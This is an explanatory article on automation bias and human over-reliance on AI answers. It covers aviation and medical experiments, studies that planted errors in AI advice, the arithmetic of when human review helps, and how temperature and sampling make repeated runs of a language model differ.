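# Automation bias and trust in AI answers: why repeated runs differ and how to challenge them

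## What automation bias is and how a language model produces an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists began to study it in the 1990s, in pilots whose cockpit computers monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It is now also a concern with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people consult about diagnoses, contracts, research and code. A further complication is that the same model can give a different answer when someone asks the same question again.

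A lawyer might give a model the facts of a contract dispute and both parties' arguments, and ask who should win. If the model answers in several orderly paragraphs that the buyer should, she might advise her client on that basis. A colleague who enters the identical text could get an equally orderly answer that the seller should win. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) assembled 500 questions of this kind from real cases. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, sometimes favoured different parties when asked exactly the same question again, even at a temperature of zero (temperature is a setting that controls random choice).

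The lawyer acted on her answer without checking it because of how people treat advice from machines, and her colleague got a different answer because of how the model generates text. These causes are separate, but they combined in her case because she saw only one answer, which gave no sign that another attempt would have produced a different one.

### The aviation experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996 as a mental shortcut in which people rely on a computer's cue instead of carefully examining the evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A lawyer who cites a non-existent case from a model's memo commits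 an error of commission. If she overlooks a missed filing deadline because the memo omits it, she commits an error of omission.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that measured both. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always correct. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

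| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 65% is a share of directives, not of people. One student followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% of the group followed all six.

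However, the bottom row shows that the students with the aid did better overall. Anyone who followed the aid every time would have scored 88, almost exactly what they achieved. They caught between five and six of the twelve faults, but lost about as many points on events where the aid was right. The aid was therefore worth having, but its users still missed events that people without it almost never missed.

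Aviation Today (2000) reported Skitka's explanations: people take the path of least effort, work less hard when they share a task, and treat the computer as an authority. The students' questionnaires fit the second explanation, since those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation among 39 people who answered after the flights, so it cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

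Professional pilots made a similar mistake to the undergraduates. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which Aviation Today also described, the display showed a warning for an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would accompany a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

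Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots of highly computerised aircraft accountable for their performance made no significant difference to how careful they were. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to report this feeling. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious when people say they have checked.

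A follow-up experiment in Skitka's report tested remedies on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, nor did telling students that they must verify every directive or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them before the flights reduced only one kind. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

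### Trust, reliance and complacency

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on the subject, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance. Saying that all these people trusted the machine too much confuses the two. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system or person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is the act of using the system. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but what they actually do also depends on factors such as workload, time and confidence in their own ability. A doctor with serious doubts about a model's summary may still use it because the next patient is waiting.

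Students in the 1999 experiment estimated on average that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Although they underrated the aid, they still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives. A low opinion of a system evidently does not guarantee that people will check it. It is harder to tell from these data whether a lower opinion helps at all. The correlations in Skitka's report suggest that students who estimated more faults made fewer errors, but she interprets the same figures the opposite way.

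People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. For single answers, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

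That is a stricter standard than having the right amount of trust overall. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. But someone who correctly believes that a model is right nine times in ten, and therefore accepts everything it produces, over-relies on the one answer in ten that is wrong. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how closely differences in trust track differences in capability, and specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. A user who trusts a model equally to tidy a paragraph and to recall a court's holding has low specificity, and may be too suspicious of the edit and not suspicious enough of the holding.

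Complacency is related to automation bias. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used the word for poor monitoring, in which an operator with several things to do gives the automated task too little attention and so detects its failures late or not at all. Automation bias, in their account, occurs when people use decision aids and leads to errors of commission and omission. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. The overlap is easiest to see in omissions, since the student who stops scanning the gauges is complacent and also makes an omission error when the aid stays silent. Commission errors can be different, because a person may look straight at the contradicting gauge and still do as the aid directs.

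Researchers have since applied the concept to AI. Conti and Romeo (2025) reviewed work on automation bias in AI-assisted decisions in fields such as justice, business and healthcare, where a system typically supports a human decision-maker instead of replacing one.

Heavy reliance on a model is not always automation bias, however. People who want a particular result may use a model to supply reasons for it, which is a different failing from letting the model's answer replace their own weighing of the evidence. A lawsuit over cancelled grants from the US National Endowment for the Humanities may be an example. The plaintiffs produced a spreadsheet of prompts in which two officials asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters (Fortune, 2026). According to SDNY Blog, a legal blog,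 the court found that the officials had relied heavily on ChatGPT for their rationales, but also that an "expressly ideological method of classification" had driven the terminations.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far, which at the start is the user's question and any instructions from the software around it. From this text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

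Suppose that the answer in the contract dispute has reached the words "judgment should go to the". The model might give "buyer" a probability of 55% and "seller" 42%, with the remainder spread over other tokens (these figures are invented). If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, both words will come up regularly, "buyer" somewhat more often. The model then bases all later tokens on text that includes the chosen word. After "seller", the likely continuations are reasons why the seller should win. Each finished answer therefore reads as a settled argument, and the reader cannot see how likely the other outcome was.

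Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They generate those steps the same way they generate the answer, so two attempts can diverge long before either reaches a conclusion.

Nothing in this cycle compares the text with a law report or a patient's chart unless someone has connected the model to such a source. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024) describes the procedure as predicting the next word from statistical correlations in large datasets, and warns that it can produce plausible-sounding but inaccurate information. True statements are often the likelier continuation, which is largely why models are useful. But a false statement can also be likely, and it comes out in the same fluent prose. In the flight experiment, the gauges were on the same screen as the faulty directive, whereas the lawyer has to find a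 source to check her memo against.

A run is one complete generation of an answer to a prompt. A rerun submits the same prompt again in a new session, because in a continuing conversation the model's input would also include the earlier answer.

### Variation and error

Comparing two runs does not always reveal whether either is wrong. Suppose the lawyer asks how long her client has to appeal, and the correct answer is 30 days. If one run answers "30 days" and another "the client must file within thirty days of judgment", only the wording differs, and both are correct. If one run gives 30 days and another 60, they differ in substance. Because the question has only one right answer, at least one run must be wrong, though the user does not yet know which. If every run gives 60 days, they all agree in substance but are all wrong.

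Many professional questions have no single right answer, so even a difference in substance between runs does not necessarily mean that one has failed. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, discusses a model that gives several answers to one legal question. If the law allows more than one approach, some or even all of the answers may be viable rather than made up, just as two competent lawyers may advise differently. But the paper points out that sorting the viable answers from the rest seems to require the legal expertise that the user may have hoped to do without. It adds that identical output is not guaranteed even when a question has only one correct answer. Disagreement between runs is therefore a poor guide to whether a question has more than one.

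In some work, variation between answers does harm even when each answer would be acceptable on its own. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives examples from business. New employees should all hear the same account of company policy, and a bank that words its disclosures differently from one customer to the next risks breaking the rules. The paper mainly addresses questions that mean the same but are worded differently, which is a broader problem than rerunning one fixed prompt. The bank needs answers that are both uniform and correct, and uniformity is easier to test because it only requires comparing the outputs. If every run gives 60 days, someone still has to look up the rule to find out whether that is right.

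## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

A wrong answer does harm only after someone accepts it. With a chatbot, the person first decides to ask, then reads a reply that usually sounds confident, perhaps without having tried to answer the question alone, and comes away more or less confident. Doubt at any of these points could stop the error. Experiments bear on each point, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

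Much of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. (In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the others, with a short justification either way.

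Across five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

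Press coverage, such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, presented the main results together as if they came from one experiment, but they come from different ones:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" and blank answers | 44% | 3% | Second experiment, 310 people |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | Third experiment, unpaid groups |
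| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Unpaid groups, pooled across experiments |

In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants without AI declined 32% of the questions and got 28% right, leaving 40% wrong. Those with AI declined 2% and got 11% right, leaving 87% wrong.

### Deciding to ask

Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and those who trusted AI more opened it more often. In the film experiments, unpaid participants who could request advice did so on more than five of the six questions. This is not surprising, since asking took one click and most people could not answer the questions unaided. A small penalty for mistakes made participants somewhat more selective. In the fourth experiment, those who earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one asked for advice on 4.53 questions on average, compared with 5.27 among unpaid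 participants.

Search engines and writing programs often show AI answers that nobody asked for. Marcoccia and colleagues imitated this in their last experiment by displaying the advice automatically. Among unpaid participants, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, compared with a fall from 32% to 2% in the nearly identical experiment where people had to request the advice. Whether people asked for the advice seems to have made little difference.

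### Fluency and confident tone

A model's wrong answers sound like its right ones, so tone does little to help readers tell them apart. Human experts hedge or admit that a question is outside their field, which prompts listeners to think twice. Shaw argues in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that AI seldom does either. Some users still treat tone as evidence. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked people to justify medical decisions they had made with a chatbot's help, and one replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

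It is less clear how much the AI's tone contributes to this acceptance. Shaw and Nave's model always presented its wrong answers confidently, so they had no hesitant version to compare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the idea that fluent language worsens automation bias as plausible, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

People also accept wrong answers from machines that don't write prose. Short, wrong instructions misled the students in the 1999 flight simulator. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a suggested category for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right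 and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A bare category was enough to mislead specialists, so fluency cannot fully explain why people accept wrong answers. Fluency and the reasons a model gives may still add to the effect. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate.

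### Skipping one's own attempt

Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited part of a task, such as arithmetic, but stays in charge of the reasoning. In their first experiment, participants who had opened the chat followed the model's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they were evidently only somewhat able to tell the two apart.

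Some reports of this research give the second figure as 80% and others as 73%, and both are correct. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone, while the 73% pools all three, including groups who worked under time pressure or for pay. In the pooled data, people followed the wrong advice 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

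Both figures also exclude puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat. With those puzzles included, participants in the first experiment asked for and followed the model's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which it would have given one.

People who follow a wrong answer from AI may still have tried the puzzle themselves. The planted mistake was one people often make anyway, and participants without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Someone could reach the wrong answer alone and then see the same answer from the model. Shaw and Nave would count this as surrender because they inferred surrender from the final answer. Accuracy is a cleaner measure of the advice's effect. When the model was set up to give a wrong answer, participants with access to it got 31.5% right, about 14 percentage points lower than those without AI.

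The film experiments give better evidence that advice replaces answers people would have worked out or remembered themselves. Participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer of them right, so some must have given up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues found this striking because people usually give advice too little weight. In earlier research, people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

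Skipping the attempt may also reduce how much people learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines students' work on maths problems and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time they spent and the knowledge they built. The paper contrasts this with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which saved time without a similar loss, and attributes the difference to surrender. That explanation is inferred from the results, since nobody observed the students' reasoning. If it is right, relying on a model now would make people less able to check it later.

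### Feeling surer afterwards

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chat reported average confidence of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because people with the chat also got more puzzles right (about 51%, compared with 46%, averaged over puzzles with right and wrong advice). But their confidence was 12 points higher, while their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Participants who received wrong answers from the model more often did not report significantly lower confidence.

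Confidence still predicted accuracy to some extent. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and a rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. The mismatch was much worse on the film questions, where confidence rose to two and a half times its former level while accuracy fell to a third.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice which conflicts with a person's hunch would normally make them less sure. They suggest that a fluent answer may end deliberation before the person has weighed it against their own view. They also compare this with earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. A search can turn up sources that disagree, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, as it did for the lawyer with the contract dispute. That tends to remove the uncertainty that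 might lead someone to check a second source.

### Pay, feedback and training

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would reject more wrong advice if they had a reason to be careful. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

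Because the same group received both pay and feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Pay alone did less in the film experiments. In the fourth, it raised accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% or 28% that people reached without AI, and raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. The tasks and payments differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that feedback may have accounted for much of the effect. If so, the result is less encouraging for professionals, who rarely learn within seconds whether an answer was right.

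The workers who most need protection usually have some expertise, and many employers offer them courses on AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

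The physicians given altered suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The altered suggestions contained errors in only three of the six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the gap there was about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained physicians were still susceptible to automation bias. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the physicians who saw the altered suggestions may have done worse or better than they would have on their own. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals on 72 AI-trained physicians.

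### What planted errors can and cannot show

When someone follows a model's advice in ordinary use, it is difficult to tell whether they are being careless or reasonably relying on a source that is usually right. Researchers can solve part of this problem by planting errors at random. They can then compare similar people on the same question, some given right advice and some given wrong, and attribute the difference in their answers to the advice.

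Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on a model that is nearly always wrong cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but the participants did not know that the model was weak. The researchers never showed them its name. Most participants could not answer the questions themselves, and anyone used to better models might reasonably have expected the answers to be right. Those in the unpaid groups also had nothing to lose by repeating the model's answer, although "I don't know" answers became much rarer in the paid groups too, where a wrong answer cost money. The experiments establish that people defer to bad advice when they have no obvious sign that it is bad. This deference is a serious problem, but it is not necessarily irrational.

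Neither set of experiments measures how often AI misleads people in practice, because the researchers chose how often it would be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. If participants had used one of these models, access to AI would probably have raised their accuracy instead of cutting it to a third.

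Shaw and Nave's data also support using the chat. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 points over working alone, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. If people reacted the same way whatever the error rate, access to the model would help on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, it would raise accuracy by about 23 points. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments a clean demonstration, not a complete map of everyday use.

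Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Shaw and Nave planted the mistake people are most prone to make, which is hard to notice. With a familiar system, though, a physician might know from experience where it tends to fail. Opportunities to check answers also differ. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere.

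*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with medical consultations. A classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. However, the test compared the notes as a whole. If PreA was usually right, physicians who copied it and physicians who reasoned independently would mostly write similar notes, so a few copied errors would be hard to detect.

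### Failing to use right answers

People can also fail to use a right answer that is available to them. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to assess medical scenarios as though they were at home. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

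When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. They chose what to do about as well as the control group did.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then left many of the relevant conditions the models had mentioned out of their own answers.

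The users' main difficulty here was telling good suggestions from bad ones, not simply distrust. People who accept wrong answers have the same difficulty. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions that users finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the models' suggestions overall. Inconsistent advice made the problem worse. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

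These models were from 2024, as was the trial of physicians that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes. The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual references alone or those references plus a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who used the model gained almost none of its advantage.

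More recent systems have a larger advantage over physicians to lose. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which has several simulated doctors debate a case and choose tests before settling on a diagnosis. It was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park Jeong-min (2026) reported in iNews24's *"Better than a doctor"* that physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

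Park also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas a hospital would refer cases this hard to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. The study also compared the system with physicians instead of asking physicians to review its diagnoses, so it does not measure under-reliance directly. But with a gap this large, a generalist who often replaced the system's diagnosis with their own would do patients more harm than good.

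### When human review helps

Organisations often respond to worries about AI errors by requiring a person to review the output. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how good the model is and how well the reviewer can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose that the model is right with probability *p*. The reviewer catches a share *c* of its wrong answers and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right ones. Assume for now that each catch yields the right answer. The answers that are right after review consist of the model's right answers that the reviewer left alone and the wrong ones that the reviewer corrected:

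accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Review helps if this is greater than *p*, the accuracy of the model without review. Subtracting *p* from both sides and rearranging gives the condition

*c* / *f* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the model gives for every wrong one. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this is 19, so review helps only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the reviewer overrides 5% of right answers, *c* must exceed 0.95. The table gives the share of errors a reviewer must catch to do better than the model alone.

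| Model's accuracy | Reviewer overrides 5% of right answers | Reviewer overrides 1% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 5% | more than 1% |
| 80% | more than 20% | more than 4% |
| 95% | more than 95% | more than 19% |
| 99% | impossible | more than 99% |

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants without pay or feedback rejected 20.0% of the model's wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones. At those rates, participants would get more puzzles right than the model only if it was right less than about 62% of the time. With pay and feedback, they rejected 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones, which raises the threshold to about 84%. If the model's accuracy were above the threshold, participants would get more puzzles right by copying its answer every time. Both thresholds are slightly too high, because some people who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with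 another wrong one.

The assumption that each catch leads to the right answer matters more in difficult work, because a physician may correctly doubt a diagnosis without knowing the true one. If only a share *r* of catches lead to the right answer, *c* in the formula becomes *c* × *r*. Suppose a system is right 83% of the time, like Microsoft's on the hardest cases, and a physician overrides 5% of its right diagnoses. If every catch led to the right diagnosis, the physician would have to catch more than 24% of the errors. If only 36% did, which was the physicians' success rate with references, the requirement would rise to 68%. It could be higher still, since the cases the system gets wrong may also be harder than average for people.

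Reviewing an accurate model can still be worthwhile. The formula counts every error equally, but a hospital may accept several minor mistakes in exchange for catching one lethal dose. Questioning a right answer also does damage only if the reviewer replaces it with a wrong one, so a reviewer who checks doubtful answers against a reliable source, instead of substituting their own opinion, can question many right answers and still keep *f* close to zero.

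### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but *c* probably falls as models improve. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that complacency is a particular risk with highly reliable systems. A clinician who rarely sees an AI model make a mistake may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

Rare errors also give people little chance to learn. Half of the model's answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were wrong, so participants who received feedback soon had evidence that they should be careful. If a model were right 95% of the time, about 70% of people who asked it seven questions would see no errors. They would have no experience of what its mistakes look like, and good reason to expect the next answer to be right.

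A careful reviewer can also be discouraged by how many of their objections turn out to be mistaken. Out of 1,000 answers from such a model, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong answers and objects to 5% of the right ones makes 25 justified objections and about 48 mistaken ones. This reviewer is ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, far better than Shaw and Nave's participants managed, yet two thirds of the objections are mistaken. Colleagues who see this record may start to ignore the objections, and the reviewer may stop raising them.

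There is less direct evidence on this problem than on open acceptance of frequent errors. In the experiments with planted errors, the AI was wrong on anywhere from 30% of the later mammograms to nearly all of the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The arithmetic does show that doubting a good model's answers indiscriminately is a poor strategy. The reviewer needs some sign of which answers are more likely to be wrong, and one candidate is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

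## Random choice of words and hidden changes in the input

A person who puts the same question to a model twice can get different answers for two common reasons. The software picks each token partly at random, and the text that reaches the model may have changed even though the question has not. (Rounding and server load can make answers differ even when neither reason applies.)

### From scores to probabilities

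At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the software picks it. *T* is the temperature, a number greater than zero. The expression exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718. Σⱼ means the sum over every token *j* in the vocabulary. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

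Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that their scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which total 12.87, so the probabilities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Two runs pick the same token if both pick the first, both the second or both the third. The chance of this is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 0.46, so the runs differ at this token 54% of the time. Other temperatures give different figures for the same scores:

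| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1% |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. With a gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring token is 1.6 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, 2.7 times at 0.5 and 148 times at 0.1, so halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes only a modest difference. With a gap of 5, it is already 148 times as likely at a temperature of 1. Tokens that are almost forced, such as the "of" in "breach of contract", therefore come out the same on nearly every run, and runs differ mainly where the top scores are close.

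At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

A low temperature makes the most likely token come up more often, whether or not that token is right. If the second token in the example led to the correct answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut its chance of being picked from 35% to 27%.

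### Top-p sampling and the reasons for random choice

Most systems also exclude very unlikely tokens before they pick one. In top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a threshold. It discards the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. With a threshold of 0.9 in the example at temperature 1, the first two tokens reach 0.92, so the software discards the third. Rescaling gives the first two probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and two runs differ 47% of the time instead of 54%.

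In practice the threshold is often much higher. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives typical values of 0.99 or 0.999 and describes the purpose as avoiding nonsensical output. All three tokens in the example would remain at a threshold of 0.99. But a real vocabulary contains many unsuitable tokens, and their small probabilities add up. If they had a combined probability of 0.5% at each step, an answer of 500 tokens would include at least one of them 92% of the time. Top-p sampling is meant to remove these tokens, and at the usual thresholds it hardly affects the choice between two plausible words with similar probabilities.

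Providers could avoid all random choice by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but people sometimes want varied output. Someone who asks for a product name ten times would get little from ten identical suggestions. Greedy decoding can also make long passages repetitive. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, recommends a temperature near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions and near 1 for creative work.

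A lawyer has less use for variety, but random choice can show her that an answer was a close call. In the contract example, "buyer" was only somewhat more likely than "seller". With greedy decoding, she and her colleague would both have read that the buyer should win, with no sign that the choice was close.

### How one early difference spreads

Once two runs have produced different tokens, they continue from different texts. Sometimes only the phrasing changes. But if one analysis begins with the delivery clause and the other with the warranty, they may cover different facts and cite different rules, and one may omit the point that settles the case.

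Longer answers give two runs more chances to differ. If the runs had a 1% chance of differing at each token, they would still be identical after 100 tokens 37% of the time, but after 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. The 1% is invented, and real differences cluster where the top candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. Still, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer begins, and two such runs are very unlikely to stay identical throughout.

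Repeated runs can diverge early even without random choice. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues that used greedy decoding and varied only the computing set-up. The reasoning models' outputs diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem. On a set of competition maths problems, output length varied by up to 9,000 tokens and accuracy by up to 9%.

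The texts nearly always diverged, but accuracy changed much less. Many of the different texts probably reached the same answer, although accuracy can also stay steady when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Long reasoning gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. Anthropic observed that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which was partly why the company's own tests missed the faults it was investigating.

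### What users can still set

Ordinary chat apps seldom show a temperature setting. Programmers have usually had one in the API, the interface through which their software sends requests to a model, but on many recent models the setting has no effect or has been removed.

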